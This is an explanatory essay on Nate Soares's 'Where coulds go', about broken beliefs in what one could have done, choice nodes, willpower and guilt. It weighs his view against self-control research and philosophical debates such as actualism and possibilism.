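# "Where coulds go": Nate Soares on choice, counterfactuals and guilt

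## The essay and the Replacing Guilt series

*Where coulds go*, by Nate Soares (2015), is a short essay about self-blame. Soares points out that nobody feels guilty for failing to cure Alzheimer's disease by snapping their fingers, but many people feel terrible for failing to stop playing Civilization, an absorbing strategy game, at a reasonable hour. The difference is that the players believe they could have stopped. Soares thinks they are usually wrong, because by midnight they had little power to stop. He places the real choice hours earlier, when they decided whether to start a game.

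Soares uses "could" as a noun. A person's "coulds" are their beliefs about which options were open to them, and a could is "broken" when the belief is mistaken. The title refers to the point in an evening, or in a quarrel, where such a belief belongs.

### Soares and his blog

Soares posted the essay on his personal blog, Minding Our Way, on 17 August 2015. He had been running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term safety of artificial intelligence, for eleven weeks. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from that June, he said he had just become executive director and offered to discuss MIRI's technical work and "personal growth and mindhacking", roughly the deliberate retraining of one's own habits of thought. He often wrote about mindhacking on the blog, and the essay is part of that writing.

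MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Soares as the primary author of most of the institute's "agent foundations" agenda, which is theoretical research on how to align intelligent machines with human interests. Before MIRI he was a software engineer at Google. According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, he moved from executive director to president in 2023, as MIRI turned from research towards warning policymakers and the public about AI. He was still president in October 2026, when *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) described him as coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay's material is much more domestic than the book's, with examples such as video games, novels that are hard to put down, and an acquaintance who provokes shouting matches.

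The essay is part of a series called Replacing Guilt. The opening post, *Replacing guilt* by So8res (2015), is dated 19 April 2015 (So8res is Soares's username on several forums). Soares said he would write the series "over the next few weeks", but it took him nearly a year. The preceding essay, *Not yet gods* by Soares (2015), is dated 9 August, which fits his remark in "Where coulds go" that he had made a related point "last week".

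Most people now probably find the series somewhere other than the blog. *Replacing Guilt* is also on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. A third copy, *Replacing Guilt* by So8res (2022), is on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. With Soares's permission, Gianluca Truda read and produced an audio version, *Replacing Guilt* by Truda and Soares (2021), which is more than five and a half hours long.

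### What the series is for

Soares wanted to help people get rid of guilt-based motivation entirely, meaning the habit of acting mainly to avoid or relieve guilt. He described two kinds of people who have this habit. One binge-watches television, feels awful, and turns that feeling into a burst of work the next day. The other feels guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse, and so wears themselves out week after week. Soares called guilt an "unhealthy and inefficient" source of motivation and thought it especially common among effective altruists. He wanted to replace it with intrinsic motivation, where people work on something because they want the result.

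Soares bases his advice on his own and his friends' experience, and presents it that way. He has closely watched many people who feel guilty, but he cites no trials of his methods in the opening post, and readers' praise does not substitute for trials.

Soares explains the order of the parts only about a third of the way through the series. He knew how to confront one kind of guilt directly, the guilt of being unable to act as one wishes, so he used the early essays to convert other kinds into that one.

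Soares begins with what he calls listless guilt, the vague sense after a day of video games that one ought to be doing something else. His remedy is to find something worth fighting for, so that the guilt at least becomes guilt about failing at a particular thing. One obstacle is the belief that people care only about their own feelings, which Soares answers with a fable about a robot that collects stamps. The robot has no direct access to the outside world, yet it pursues actual stamps. People are in a similar position and can also care about things outside their own heads.

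The next part, "Drop your obligations", deals with guilt that comes from treating one's aims as duties. The third part, "Half monkey, half god", deals with the guilt that remains, which is the most stubborn kind and, Soares thinks, the most common. People feel it when they sincerely want to do something, decide to do it, and later see that they did something else. The part's title reflects his view that people have enormous ambitions and brains they can control only some of the time. "Where coulds go" is the eighth of the eleven essays in this part. Some of the others discuss guilt itself, which Soares compares to a threat that has failed if anyone has to carry it out.

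The next part, "The dark world", contains ten essays on how to look at a world with so much suffering without explaining the suffering away or giving up. One piece of advice is to choose "bad" calmly when the only alternative is "worse". The last part, "Fire within", is about drive and recommends desperation, recklessness and defiance, which Soares admits are dubious virtues. In introducing one of the later runs of essays, Soares wrote that he hoped to bring readers to a point from which guilt motivation "seems quaint".

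### "Should" before "could"

The three essays in "Drop your obligations" are about the word "should", and they prepare the reader for how Soares later treats "could".

Soares begins with a person who wakes up ill and thinks, "I should go to the pharmacy before work." This wording makes the errand a test of character, and skipping it counts as slight evidence that the person is incompetent or bad. Soares suggests thinking instead, "If I went to the pharmacy, I would feel better at work today." This gives the reason for going and leaves skipping the errand as an option, with a downside that a sensible person might accept. In *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, Akash explains that "should" makes one option look like what a good person does and gives the other a value of negative infinity, so the person never weighs the two.

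*Not because you should* discusses when the word "should" is useful. Soares describes a friend who could not make herself clean her room. When he asked whether she had considered not forcing herself, she said the room would then stay dirty. Soares disagreed. He thought that either she would discover she didn't care, in which case a messy room was fine, or part of her would start to worry, and she could work with that part and find a time to clean because she wanted to.

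This is a bit quick, because it leaves out the person who wants a clean room, has dropped all sense of obligation, and still does not clean it. Soares acknowledges this gap in passing, as the "hitch" that people decide A is best and find themselves doing B anyway, and he promises to return to it a few posts later. He does so partly in "Where coulds go".

Soares's main argument against "should" is that it doesn't help someone who is still deciding. He thinks that when people say "I should do X", they often mean that they would conclude X was best if they knew more or thought about it for longer. But someone still deliberating can't easily know what they would conclude, and someone who has finished can simply do X without the label. He compares the usual practice to deciding on the answer to an algebra problem before solving it, then feeling guilty when the answer turns out to be wrong. "Shoulds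 are for retrospectives, not for deliberation," he writes. Someone may fairly say afterwards that pressing the green button would have been better, but at the time they could only compare the buttons using what they knew.

Soares sometimes has people apply the label as soon as they have finished weighing their options, and sometimes leaves it to "the historians", who know how things turned out. Suppose someone presses the red button on good evidence and learns the next day that the green one was better. They did what they should have done judging by their own deliberation, but not judging by hindsight. Soares does not separate these standards, though it seems unfair to blame anyone based on hindsight alone.

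One worry is that people who give up their shoulds will behave worse. Soares takes the case of someone torn between buying an ice cream and giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. He concedes that some people, without the feeling of obligation, will buy the ice cream and never think about malaria again. But he expects that far more charity is lost when people mistake their own generous wishes for outside demands and come to resent them. He may be right, but he gives no figures. His argument about "could" does not depend on this guess about how many people there are of each type.

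The last of the three essays comes closest to that argument. Soares imagines someone with vast computing power and complete knowledge of your brain, who prints out a list of what you should do. He says the list would contain nothing psychologically unrealistic. It would no more include working sixteen hours a day in high spirits than snapping your fingers to cure Alzheimer's. The finger-snap example thus already appears in this essay about "should", where it illustrates that what a person should do has to be something they can do.

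Soares does not explain how "could" and "should" fit together, but the connection is easy to infer. If "should" labels the best available option, then somebody has to decide first which options are available, and that is a question about "could". A mistake at this stage affects every later step. A player who lists "stop at midnight by force of will" as an option will reasonably judge it the best one, conclude that they should have done it, and feel guilty, even if the only error was including it in the list.

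### Counterfactuals and choice nodes

A counterfactual is a supposition about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. A woman walks home in the rain without her umbrella and thinks that if she had brought it, she would be dry. To judge whether that is true, she imagines having the umbrella, keeps almost everything else the same, including the rain and the length of the walk, and works out what follows. She can't go back and check, but the answer still isn't up to her. If the umbrella has a large hole in it, the thought is false. People reason the same way about choices they have yet to make. In his sentence about the pharmacy, Soares asks the patient to suppose a trip they may never take and to consider how the day would go.

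The result an action *would* have had is a separate matter from whether anyone *could* have taken it. The woman would have been dry with her umbrella even if it was locked in a car on the other side of town. If a snap of the fingers had cured Alzheimer's, millions of people would be better off, but nobody feels bad about this. The Civilization player tends to confuse the two. "If I had stopped at midnight, I would have slept properly" is surely true, but Soares doubts the further claim that "I could have stopped at midnight." Without that claim, the lost sleep is still a pity, but it is hard to see what the player has to feel guilty about.

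The other idea is the decision tree. For example, a friend invites a man to dinner across town. He can accept or decline. If he accepts, he can drive or take the train, and if he drives, he can drink wine with the meal or stick to water. In the tree, each choice is a point, or node, with a line leading out of it for each option. Each of the four routes through the tree is one way the evening might go. The order of the choices matters, because a man who takes the train never has to turn down wine for the sake of the drive home.

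Some forks in the drawing are outside his control, such as whether the train runs late. For Soares, a choice node (he also says "action node") is a moment when a person's judgement determines what they do. It can be hard to tell whether a fork qualifies, especially for the person facing it. A man reaching for his fourth drink may feel that he is choosing, when thirst, habit and good company have mostly determined what he does. Soares complains that people draw their choice nodes in the wrong places, usually too late.

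### What the essay does not claim

In *Not yet gods*, Soares argues that people's estimates of what they can do are badly calibrated. He writes that he is not "making a point about the illusion of free will", and he allows that there is a sense in which people could do things that they do not do.

That position requires some coulds about the past to be true. If nobody could ever have acted otherwise, every could would be broken, including the belief that the player could have left the game alone at eight o'clock. Looking for an earlier choice, as Soares advises, would then turn up nothing. Soares does not specify in either essay exactly which sense of "could" he means, or explain how a choice can be real in a brain that runs on cause and effect.

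Soares says that willpower works, but only rarely, and that it makes a poor plan. The essay does not mention decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, although Soares published technical papers on it that year.

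## Where the choice lies: broken coulds and choice nodes

A week before "Where coulds go", Soares asked in "Not yet gods" why people feel guilty about failing at things nobody can do. Some feel guilty that they don't work until they drop every day, which he calls a psychological impossibility. Others feel guilty that they haven't managed to drop an unwanted habit of thought without practice, which he calls a cognitive impossibility. He answers that their coulds are broken, and that they wrongly think they could have avoided feeling anxious at a party or switched off *House of Cards* between episodes.

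Soares blames a false picture of the mind, in which a person stands apart from their own brain and picks what it will do. He replies that "choice is a cognitive pattern", meaning that choosing is something the brain does, with whatever habits and impulses it has at the time. He doesn't think this makes free will an illusion. Someone who gets anxious at parties may well become calmer by practising or by changing their surroundings, but not by deciding at the door to be calm. Soares compares such a person to a monkey that is trying hard, and he recommends training the monkey rather than scolding it.

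### Moving the choice earlier

"Where coulds go" also argues that people can be wrong about when a choice occurs. A Civilization player who stayed up until four and plans to try harder next time is relying on a method that has just failed. The player thinks the choice came at turn 347, when they decided to play one more round, and again at every turn between midnight and four. Soares puts it at the start of the evening, writing that "if you have to apply willpower, you've already missed the choice node."

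In his other main example, someone keeps getting into shouting matches with an irritating acquaintance. They resolve each time to stay calm, but it never quite works. Soares suggests that they notice what happens five minutes before the shouting starts and leave the room then. For other bad patterns, he tells readers to ask what happened an hour, five minutes and sixty seconds beforehand, and to look for a moment when acting differently would have been easy.

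The rule about willpower is too sweeping. It suits activities that are hard to stop, such as games and quarrels. But someone who dreads running needs willpower at the front door to start, and it would be odd to tell them that they have missed the choice. Putting their shoes out the night before may help, but they still have to go outside.

Soares applies the rule to his own reading. He knows that he binge-reads good books, so he counts a whole novel as one "atomic action" that may take five to twenty hours and offers no choice node along the way. He therefore has to ask whether he can spare up to twenty hours, rather than whether to read one chapter before bed.

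He also recalls suggesting that people promise themselves never to use willpower to escape a situation. He is probably thinking of *Deregulating Distraction, Moving Towards the Goal, and Level Hopping*, a post he wrote for LessWrong and later copied to his blog. As a child he had an allowance of perhaps a dollar a week, and when he wanted a toy his father would shrug and say, "It's your money." He rarely spent it. As an adult he began telling himself, "It's your time." He let himself have any distraction he really wanted and resolved not to use willpower to cut it short.

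Because he knew that an addiction would have to run its course, he became much more careful about starting one. He ignored recommendations for television shows and preferred not to learn even the premise. He chose films over series and single novels over long sequences. He called this "playing chicken against myself". He offers his account of what worked for him as evidence only for people with a similar personality.

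### What an evening is worth

Some invented numbers, which are not Soares's, show how much depends on the chance of stopping. Suppose an evening of Civilization is worth +3 to a player who stops at eleven and −5 to one who plays until four. Not playing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of stopping at eleven, then on average playing is worth

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5.

A player who expects to stop nine times out of ten sets *p* at 0.9, calculates that the evening is worth 2.2, and starts a game. If they stop only one time in ten, the evening is worth −4.2. The break-even point is 0.625, so playing is worthwhile only if they stop on more than five evenings in eight. The player can know exactly what they want and do the arithmetic correctly, and still choose badly because of one broken could.

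Treating the evening as an atomic action sets *p* to zero and gives −5. For the player who stops one time in ten, this is a little too pessimistic but leads to the right decision. It is a bad assumption for someone who reliably stops at eleven, who would needlessly give up an evening worth 2.2. Soares recommends pretending to have no willpower only to people who have noticed a pattern they dislike, and the calculation supports that restriction.

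Promising never to rescue yourself goes further, because a player who keeps the promise really has no chance of stopping. If they would otherwise have stopped one time in ten, each evening they play becomes 0.8 worse. In return, they can't talk themselves into a game at eight by saying they will stop at eleven. With these numbers, the promise is worth making if it prevents more than about one game in six.

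### "Will not" and "could not"

For this arithmetic, a player deciding at eight only has to predict whether they will stop, whatever the reason. "I will not stop" is therefore enough to support Soares's advice about planning. He also thinks that people are wrong to blame themselves for failing to stop, which requires the stronger claim "I could not have stopped". He rests both conclusions on the same premise, that the player's "could" is broken.

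A person's track record is more direct evidence of what they will do than of what they can't do. A player who meant to stop at eleven on twenty evenings, and played until four on eighteen of them, should expect to play until four again. But a vegetarian who has walked past the same butcher for ten years without buying anything will almost certainly not buy a chop tomorrow, even though she easily could.

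The player has at least tried to stop, and failed attempts are some evidence of inability, but they aren't conclusive because people also fail when they try half-heartedly. If a friend had offered a thousand pounds at midnight to turn off the computer, most players would have taken the money. They were able to stop in that sense, but thinking "I ought to go to bed" was not enough to make them stop.

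This is close to what Soares means when he denies that there is a choice node at midnight, and he may well be right. But this inability is weaker than his comparison with curing Alzheimer's suggests, because no amount of money would enable anyone to cure Alzheimer's with a snap of the fingers.

### Willpower in the middle of temptation

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton defends willpower as a real faculty that works while a temptation is present. He discusses experiments in which people squeezed a handgrip exerciser for as long as they could. They let go when the ache became too much, but Holton suspects they would have managed a few more seconds for a large payment. He thinks people who give in to temptation are usually more like these subjects than like an athlete whose arms give way during a pull-up. They decide to give in because resisting is so hard,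 not because they are "literally powerless". If he is right, many of the coulds Soares calls broken are true, although acting on them would have taken great effort.

For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed in advance to defeat desires a person expects to have later, and willpower is the effort of refusing to reconsider it. A player can safely remind themselves that they resolved to stop at eleven. But if they reconsider whether to stop, they suspend the resolution, and the desire to play will probably win. Holton compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water.

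Some of Holton's evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who let children either ring a bell and get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting. Those who succeeded often covered their eyes or sang to themselves, and one took a nap. Holton also relied on early studies of "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, but he warned that this work was not yet secure. Later researchers have disputed the effect.

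Holton partly agrees with Soares. He accepts that tired people give up sooner, which makes midnight a poor time to depend on willpower, and he too relies on a decision made in advance. But he thinks the player still has something to do at eleven, which is to resist reconsidering that decision.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose theory Holton sets out and rejects, explains resistance without any special faculty. A smoker wants to quit, but whenever a cigarette is close at hand they want that cigarette more, and a single one does little harm. Ainslie suggests that the smoker can treat this cigarette as a test case, believing that they will quit if they refuse it and never quit if they smoke it. Their wish to quit then gives them a reason to refuse it. A player could see turn 347 in the same way, as settling what they will do on every later evening. Holton objects that many smokers quit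 only after several failures, so it is hard to go on believing that quitting depends on one cigarette. He adds that resisting feels like a struggle, not like one desire outweighing another.

Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, uses "atoms" for nearly the opposite of Soares's atomic action. He argues that a craving works through a stream of "response pulses", each briefly pulling a person's attention, thoughts or hands towards something. People can block a pulse with a small mental act, as they do in the Stroop task when they have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. Controlling a craving takes a long, skilled sequence of these acts.

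On this account, a reader has an enormous number of moments during a twenty-hour novel when they can exert some control. They may not be able to keep it up for long, because the craving keeps producing pulses. But they need to keep it up only until they have closed the book and left the room, and it is hard to believe that twenty hours offer no opportunity to do that.

### Evidence on acting early and acting late

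*Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016), published a few months after Soares's essay, presents a psychological theory very like his. In this theory, desire builds up in stages, and a person can intervene at each. They can choose which situations to enter, change a situation, turn their attention elsewhere, think differently about the temptation or, as a last resort, resist it. The theory predicts that earlier interventions work better. *Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021) summarizes a 2016 experiment in which students told to remove temptations from their surroundings reported more success with their academic goals than either students told to use willpower or a control group.

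Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017) followed 159 first-year university students who had each named four goals for the semester. Five times a day for a week, the students reported on their phones what they desired, how much it conflicted with their goals and how hard they were resisting it. At the end of the semester, 107 of them rated their progress. Those who had felt more temptation overall had made less progress, but how hard they had resisted made no detectable difference. The data favoured, by about 24 to 1, a model in which resistance had no effect.

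This fits Soares's view, but the researchers measured how tempted the students felt, not whether they had deliberately avoided temptation. Some students may just have been lucky in what they wanted. Inzlicht writes in *Why I Can Write Every Week But Can't Resist Carrot Cake* that people meet fewer temptations when they pursue a goal for their own reasons. Wenzel et al. (2026) likewise found in *Beyond Resistance* that people high in self-control had fewer conflicts between desires and goals and indulged selectively. Selective indulgence resembles Soares's policy on novels, though Wenzel and colleagues leave open whether people do it on purpose.

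Milyavskaya and colleagues found less support for Soares. They questioned 197 people seven times a day for a week and collected 4,462 reports of desires. When participants could satisfy a desire and didn't try to resist, they gave in 94% of the time. When they resisted at least slightly, they gave in 58.4% of the time. Resistance therefore succeeded about four times in ten, more often than Soares's "only rarely". But the study covered desires of every kind, including sleep and snacks, whereas Soares mostly discusses habits that someone has already tried and failed to break by force.

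In the same study, leaving the situation and using plain willpower were each associated with 2.28 times the odds of resisting a desire. This is only weak evidence against the idea that acting earlier is better, because the comparison covered only occasions when participants already felt the desire and could satisfy it, so even leaving was a fairly late move. On about 9% of the occasions when participants felt a desire, they couldn't act on it because they had arranged their surroundings in advance. The comparison excluded these cases, which are the closest to Soares's advice.

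Experiments that assign people a strategy give a better test, and their results are mixed. The one on students' academic goals favoured acting early, but two later trials on eating did not. Lopez, Werner and colleagues trained 360 people either to change their surroundings or to think differently about food (*Training self-regulation to promote healthy eating*). Seffen, König and Dohle (2026) report in *Self-control strategies to reduce meat consumption* that this trial gave some support to both methods but none to the idea that acting earlier works better. They also report that *A meta-analysis of financial self-control strategies* found situational and mental strategies about equally effective.

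Seffen and colleagues ran their own trial with 156 German students who regularly ate meat and wanted to eat less. For three weeks, one group received daily tips on arranging situations, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. Another received tips for the moment of temptation, a third received the two kinds on alternate days, and a control group received none. Across all four groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from 59% to 72%. The researchers detected no advantage for situational tips over tips for the moment of temptation. Students who received both kinds had a larger increase in the odds of a meat-free meal than those who received one, by a factor of 1.39, but no group clearly reduced its total meat consumption more than the others.

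The trial fell well short of its target of 252 participants, and only one of the five kinds of tip for the moment of temptation involved willpower. A plate of sausages also runs out, while a game of Civilization doesn't end until very late. The result is evidence against a general law that earlier is better, but it is only weak evidence about the choice between not starting a game and forcing yourself to stop.

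Soares's view that people overestimate their willpower has further support. The economist George Loewenstein, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Self-Control Strategies Involve Much More Than Willpower, Research Shows* (2019), partly blames failed New Year's resolutions on "naivety about the limitations of the brute-force approach". He also warns that many studies of alternatives to willpower followed small groups for short periods.

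### Why the earlier choice should be any freer

One objection is that the player also has habits and impulses at eight o'clock, when they are tired after work and the game is right there on the computer. If choice is a cognitive pattern, the same brain made both the decision to start a game and the decision to continue it. It is unclear why the earlier decision should be any freer. If it isn't, the same reasoning moves the real choice back to the day the player bought the game, and then further still.

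Soares's account requires the player's judgement to be one of the causes that settle what happens, but the earlier decision can itself have causes. He proposes to find out by experiment when judgement has this effect, and tells readers to look for the moments when "your mind is readily responding to your will".

For two weeks, a player could decide at lunch whether to play that evening and write the decision down. Suppose they decide against playing on seven days and stay away on six of them. On the other seven days they play, resolving each time to stop at eleven, and manage it once. Their judgement has a large effect at lunch and very little at eleven. This record is better evidence of what they can do than a list of late nights, because it shows whether their behaviour changes when their judgement does. Without the written decisions, they could explain any failure afterwards by saying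 that the real choice must have come earlier.

If the decision at lunch fails too, the player can try deleting the game or leaving the laptop at the office. Soares avoids the regress because the search ends at the first moment that works. He can't guarantee that everyone will find such a moment, and a person with a severe addiction may not.

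## Guilt and regret about options not taken

Suppose the Civilization player wakes at noon and feels guilty about having played until four. Soares thinks this guilt is a mistake for two reasons. In "Where coulds go", he argues that it rests on a broken could, the player's belief that they could have stopped at midnight. He argues in an earlier essay about guilt that it is supposed to keep people from doing things they will regret, so if the player feels it every weekend, it isn't working.

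The second reason doesn't depend on the first. If the player could easily have stopped at midnight, their belief was true and the first argument fails. But they still stayed up, and they will probably do it again next Saturday, however guilty they feel today.

### Whether guilt requires a "could"

The first argument assumes that guilt is out of place when a person had no alternative. The philosopher Portmore defends this assumption in *Desert, Control, and Moral Responsibility*. He calls an emotion fitting when it represents things accurately, so fear of an animal is fitting if the animal is a threat. In his view, people who feel guilty represent their discomfort as deserved for violating a legitimate demand. Nobody deserves discomfort they could not have avoided, he argues, so guilt is fitting only if the person could have acted differently.

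Portmore thinks shame works differently. He imagines a professor who calls on several men and no women during a three-hour seminar, though just as many women raised their hands. The professor can fittingly be ashamed of his character even if he could not have avoided developing it. This is a problem for Soares, because a player who accepts that they couldn't have stopped may become ashamed of being someone who can't stop.

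In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao argues that people can feel guilty without thinking they did anything wrong. At eighteen, Darin Strauss killed a classmate whose bicycle swerved in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he didn't blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. Zhao concludes that guilt involves a sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad, whether or not one is to blame.

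Zhao's example of Elvis Presley is a better test of Soares's assumption than Strauss's case, since Strauss could have taken another road. Elvis had a stillborn twin, and he told a friend that he thought he had caused the death by absorbing too many nutrients in the womb. A fetus has no options, so if Elvis's guilt was fitting, guilt doesn't require a "could". But Zhao separates whether guilt is fitting from whether anyone deserves the pain of it, and few people would have told Elvis to go on suffering.

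A more practical difficulty is that the guilt can shift to an earlier choice. The player may have been unable to stop at midnight, but Soares himself insists that they could have declined to start at eight. Not expecting to play until four is some excuse for starting, but a much weaker one for someone who has already done it eighteen times and has read Soares.

Soares seems to expect this. In an essay on shifting what guilt is about, he describes asking whether a guilty person is holding themselves to a realistic standard, and he admits that some guilt can remain afterward. His example is someone who goes to more parties than they would like because of peer pressure. He says that if they must feel guilty, it should be about the habit of giving in rather than last night's party.

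### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued for decades about a case very similar to the player's. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced it in a 1986 paper, "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. If he declines, someone less qualified will do it. He is able to write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish.

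Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They object that actualists excuse a lazy man from his duties because he is reliably lazy. Actualists reply that if he accepts, nobody will review the book.

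The player's options have the same order of value: playing until eleven is best, not playing is second and playing until four is worst. Soares's advice about planning is actualist, since he tells people to predict their own behaviour and choose accordingly. A possibilist could give the same advice to a player who can't stop, because stopping would not be an option. Actualists and possibilists disagree only about a player who could stop but won't.

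Neither possibilists nor actualists treat the professor's weakness as an excuse for not writing the review. If he accepts but doesn't write it, both can blame him for not writing, and actualists can also blame him for accepting. Jackson and Pargetter hold that even if he declines, he ought to have accepted and written the review, because doing both would have been best. Soares's first argument can't relieve the professor of guilt, because by stipulation he could have written the review.

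A third view, securitism, is closer to Soares's. Securitists ask whether any intention the professor could form today would get the review written. He should accept if, for example, he could block out a weekend and this would work, and decline if no plan he could make today would work. This is much like looking for a choice node, but securitism is a theory of what people ought to do, while Soares mainly gives advice on managing oneself.

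### Guilt as a threat

Soares's second argument begins with a tribesperson who threatens to break the legs of anyone who steals their food. If the threat works, nobody steals and nobody gets hurt. Someone who makes the same threat against anyone who looks at them funny may have to fight every day, and ought to wonder whether the threat does any good. Soares thinks people use guilt in the same way, as a penalty attached in advance to things they don't want to do. He doesn't object to guilt about kidnapping a baby, because people who would feel it never kidnap babies. But someone who feels guilty after every Netflix binge suffers the penalty repeatedly without bingeing any less.

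This is too quick. The police issue speeding fines every day, and the fines may still slow the traffic. What matters is how often people would binge without the guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late night costs the player 5, and that without guilt they would have five late nights a week, at a cost of 25. Fear of guilt cuts this to three, but each late night now costs an extra *g* in misery. The guilt is worth having if

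3(5 + *g*) < 25,

which means that *g* must be less than about 3.3. Mild guilt could therefore recur every week and still pay for itself.

Soares would probably answer that guilt doesn't reduce the number of late nights. He describes a spiral in which guilt about not working makes it harder to work, which makes people feel guiltier. Some research on procrastination supports him. According to *Attributions of Responsibility and Blame for Procrastination Behavior*, psychologists think people often avoid tasks to minimize shame, guilt and regret. A student who feels terrible about an essay may avoid opening the file for that reason.

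The kidnapping example is also poor evidence that guilt works, because most people wouldn't kidnap a baby even if they were sure of feeling fine afterwards. Soares similarly tells readers who fear they would do horrible things without guilt that they probably wouldn't, since their other reasons for behaving well would remain.

Brennan (2026), in *Coping with shame*, accepts Soares's argument and applies it to a long list of real faults, including chronic lateness and taking six months to send an invoice for $2,000. Cognitive behavioural therapy had mostly cured Brennan of unwarranted guilt, but guilt about actual wrongs remained. Brennan reasons that this guilt can't be preventing the faults, since they keep recurring.

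But Brennan thinks some other people need more shame. One heads a monastery and edits the stories its residents write about his teaching before the monastery publishes them. Brennan would be too embarrassed to do this. The example exposes a gap in Soares's test. A person who never feels guilty may have guilt that works perfectly or no guilt at all, and telling which requires looking at how they behave as well as how often they feel guilty.

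Guilt may be deserved even if it is useless. Clarke and Rawling argue in *Reason to Feel Guilty* that blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty, but that this doesn't settle whether they should, all things considered, because guilt can get in the way of other things they need to do. This is compatible with Soares's second argument, as long as he claims only that recurring guilt is a bad way to change behaviour.

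acotra, in *The missing mood about EA guilt*, objects to advice of this kind when people use it to avoid a moral disagreement. If a Catholic priest feels guilty about wanting to break his vow of celibacy, an atheist friend can help him keep it or tell him that Catholicism is false. It would be odd to treat the guilt as a problem of productivity. acotra also believes that guilt has been good for their own work, because without a sense of obligation they wouldn't attempt ambitious and frightening things.

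Soares had some evidence that guilt does work for certain people. Near the end of the series' section on guilt, he reported that three readers had told him he had broken their motivation systems. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer spur themselves on with guilt. He replied that this was partly what he intended, and that he still had to offer them something to replace the guilt. Three reports from an unknown number of readers aren't enough to tell how common the problem is. But these readers had evidently been using guilt to get some work done, and at least for a while they had nothing better to replace it.

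### What Soares keeps

Soares thinks the first shock of realizing you made a mistake is useful, but the regret that lingers afterward is not. He once had a loose plan for his girlfriend to come over at nine in the evening. Something he had started at seven ran hours late, and he didn't call her because there was no convenient moment to step out. He got home at eleven and found her sitting on the bed, worried. He felt what he calls a "suckerpunch" when he saw that her anxiety had been far worse than the slight awkwardness of making a call. He also felt regret for days. He advises learning as much as possible from the first shock and skipping the regret that follows.

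In this story Soares's "could" wasn't broken. He could have stepped out and called, and the lesson depends on that. It also depends on a counterfactual about the past, that if he had called, she wouldn't have spent the evening worrying. Without that thought, he would have had no reason to act differently next time. He accepts such thoughts but objects to people punishing themselves with them.

Soares recommends treating each recurrence of a failure as data. After a binge, a person should ask what triggered it, try a remedy, and rule that remedy out if it fails. They may also decide that a bad habit isn't worth fixing yet, and accept occasional failures so they can spend their time on something else. But he points out that five minutes a day adds up to thirty hours a year, so some small habits are worth fixing.

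In *The Curse Of The Counterfactual* (2019), P. J. Eby is much more suspicious of thoughts about what might have been. Eby teaches mindhacking and uses composite stories about clients. In one, a client called Ingvar surfs the internet when he should be working and feels guilty the whole time. Eby thinks the guilt helps him continue, because punishing himself lets him feel that he isn't the sort of bad person who doesn't care. If this is common, guilt may be worse than a failed threat, since people may feel that it makes up for what they are doing.

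Another client, Sara, believes she should have been less stubborn at a conference, because her group would then have adopted her plan. Eby asks whether this is true or whether she only wishes she had been less stubborn. The question may make her feel better, but the fact that she was stubborn doesn't show that she was right to be. If listening more would have helped, she has learned something useful. Soares's approach is better here because he can tell her to stop punishing herself without giving up that lesson.

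In the comments, a reader pointed out the resemblance to Replacing Guilt. Eby replied that Soares's tools deal with a particular "should" but may not change the belief behind it. Eby used to lie in bed thinking "I should be doing something", and traced this to a childhood memory of being screamed at over a deadline. Eby doubts that argument alone can remove a feeling that didn't come from argument, so a player might accept the whole argument of "Where coulds go" and still feel terrible.

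### When someone else is hurt

Most of Soares's examples are of people who waste their own evenings. When a failure hurts someone else, that person may have a claim to more than a quiet change of behaviour. Soares considers the objection that a friend might need to see days of regret. He compares this to groups of friends who punish anyone who outperforms them, and says he prefers friends who don't "extract their pound of flesh". This is a strange answer to someone who has spent two hours worrying about him. She may reasonably want to know that he is sorry and will call next time.

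He could tell her both without moping for days. Brennan makes this point more kindly, arguing that a sincere apology shows the injured person that you care about them, and that further self-punishment adds nothing. It can even make things worse, because friends find it hard to tell someone who is always full of self-hatred that they are annoyed. The LessWrong user Ruby similarly proposes in *The proper response to mistakes that have harmed others?* (2023) that guilt should never make things worse for the person already harmed. An unwanted apology can also make things worse for them.

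It is harder to settle who decides when the guilty person has done enough. One commenter on Ruby's post liked a ritual from the Animorphs novels, in which wrongdoers repair what they can, learn what they can, promise not to repeat the error and then claim forgiveness. Another objected that Anna might make a token effort and declare herself forgiven while Bob, whom she hurt, strongly disagrees. Soares's advice to learn the lesson and move on has the same weakness, because the guilty person decides when to move on. If the failure was private, that person suffers the consequences of moving on too soon, but if Anna moves on too soon, Bob suffers them.

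The first argument also does less to relieve guilt when there is a victim. Even if the man in Soares's shouting match really couldn't hold back once his temper had risen, his acquaintance still had to listen to the shouting, and the man still owes an apology. Soares's account at least helps him apologize for the right thing, which is staying in the room when he knew what was coming.

The psychologist Chris Moore takes a more favourable view of guilt. In Dalhousie University's *Book Talk* (2026), he advises people to "lean into it". He also advises them to check whether they are responsible for the harm, especially when someone may be exploiting their guilt. UC Davis' *Feeling guilty?* describes the work of the philosopher Tierney, who rejects the idea that blame is pointless once a wrongdoer feels guilty. If she is right, Soares's girlfriend could still reasonably have blamed him, however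 quickly he learned his lesson.

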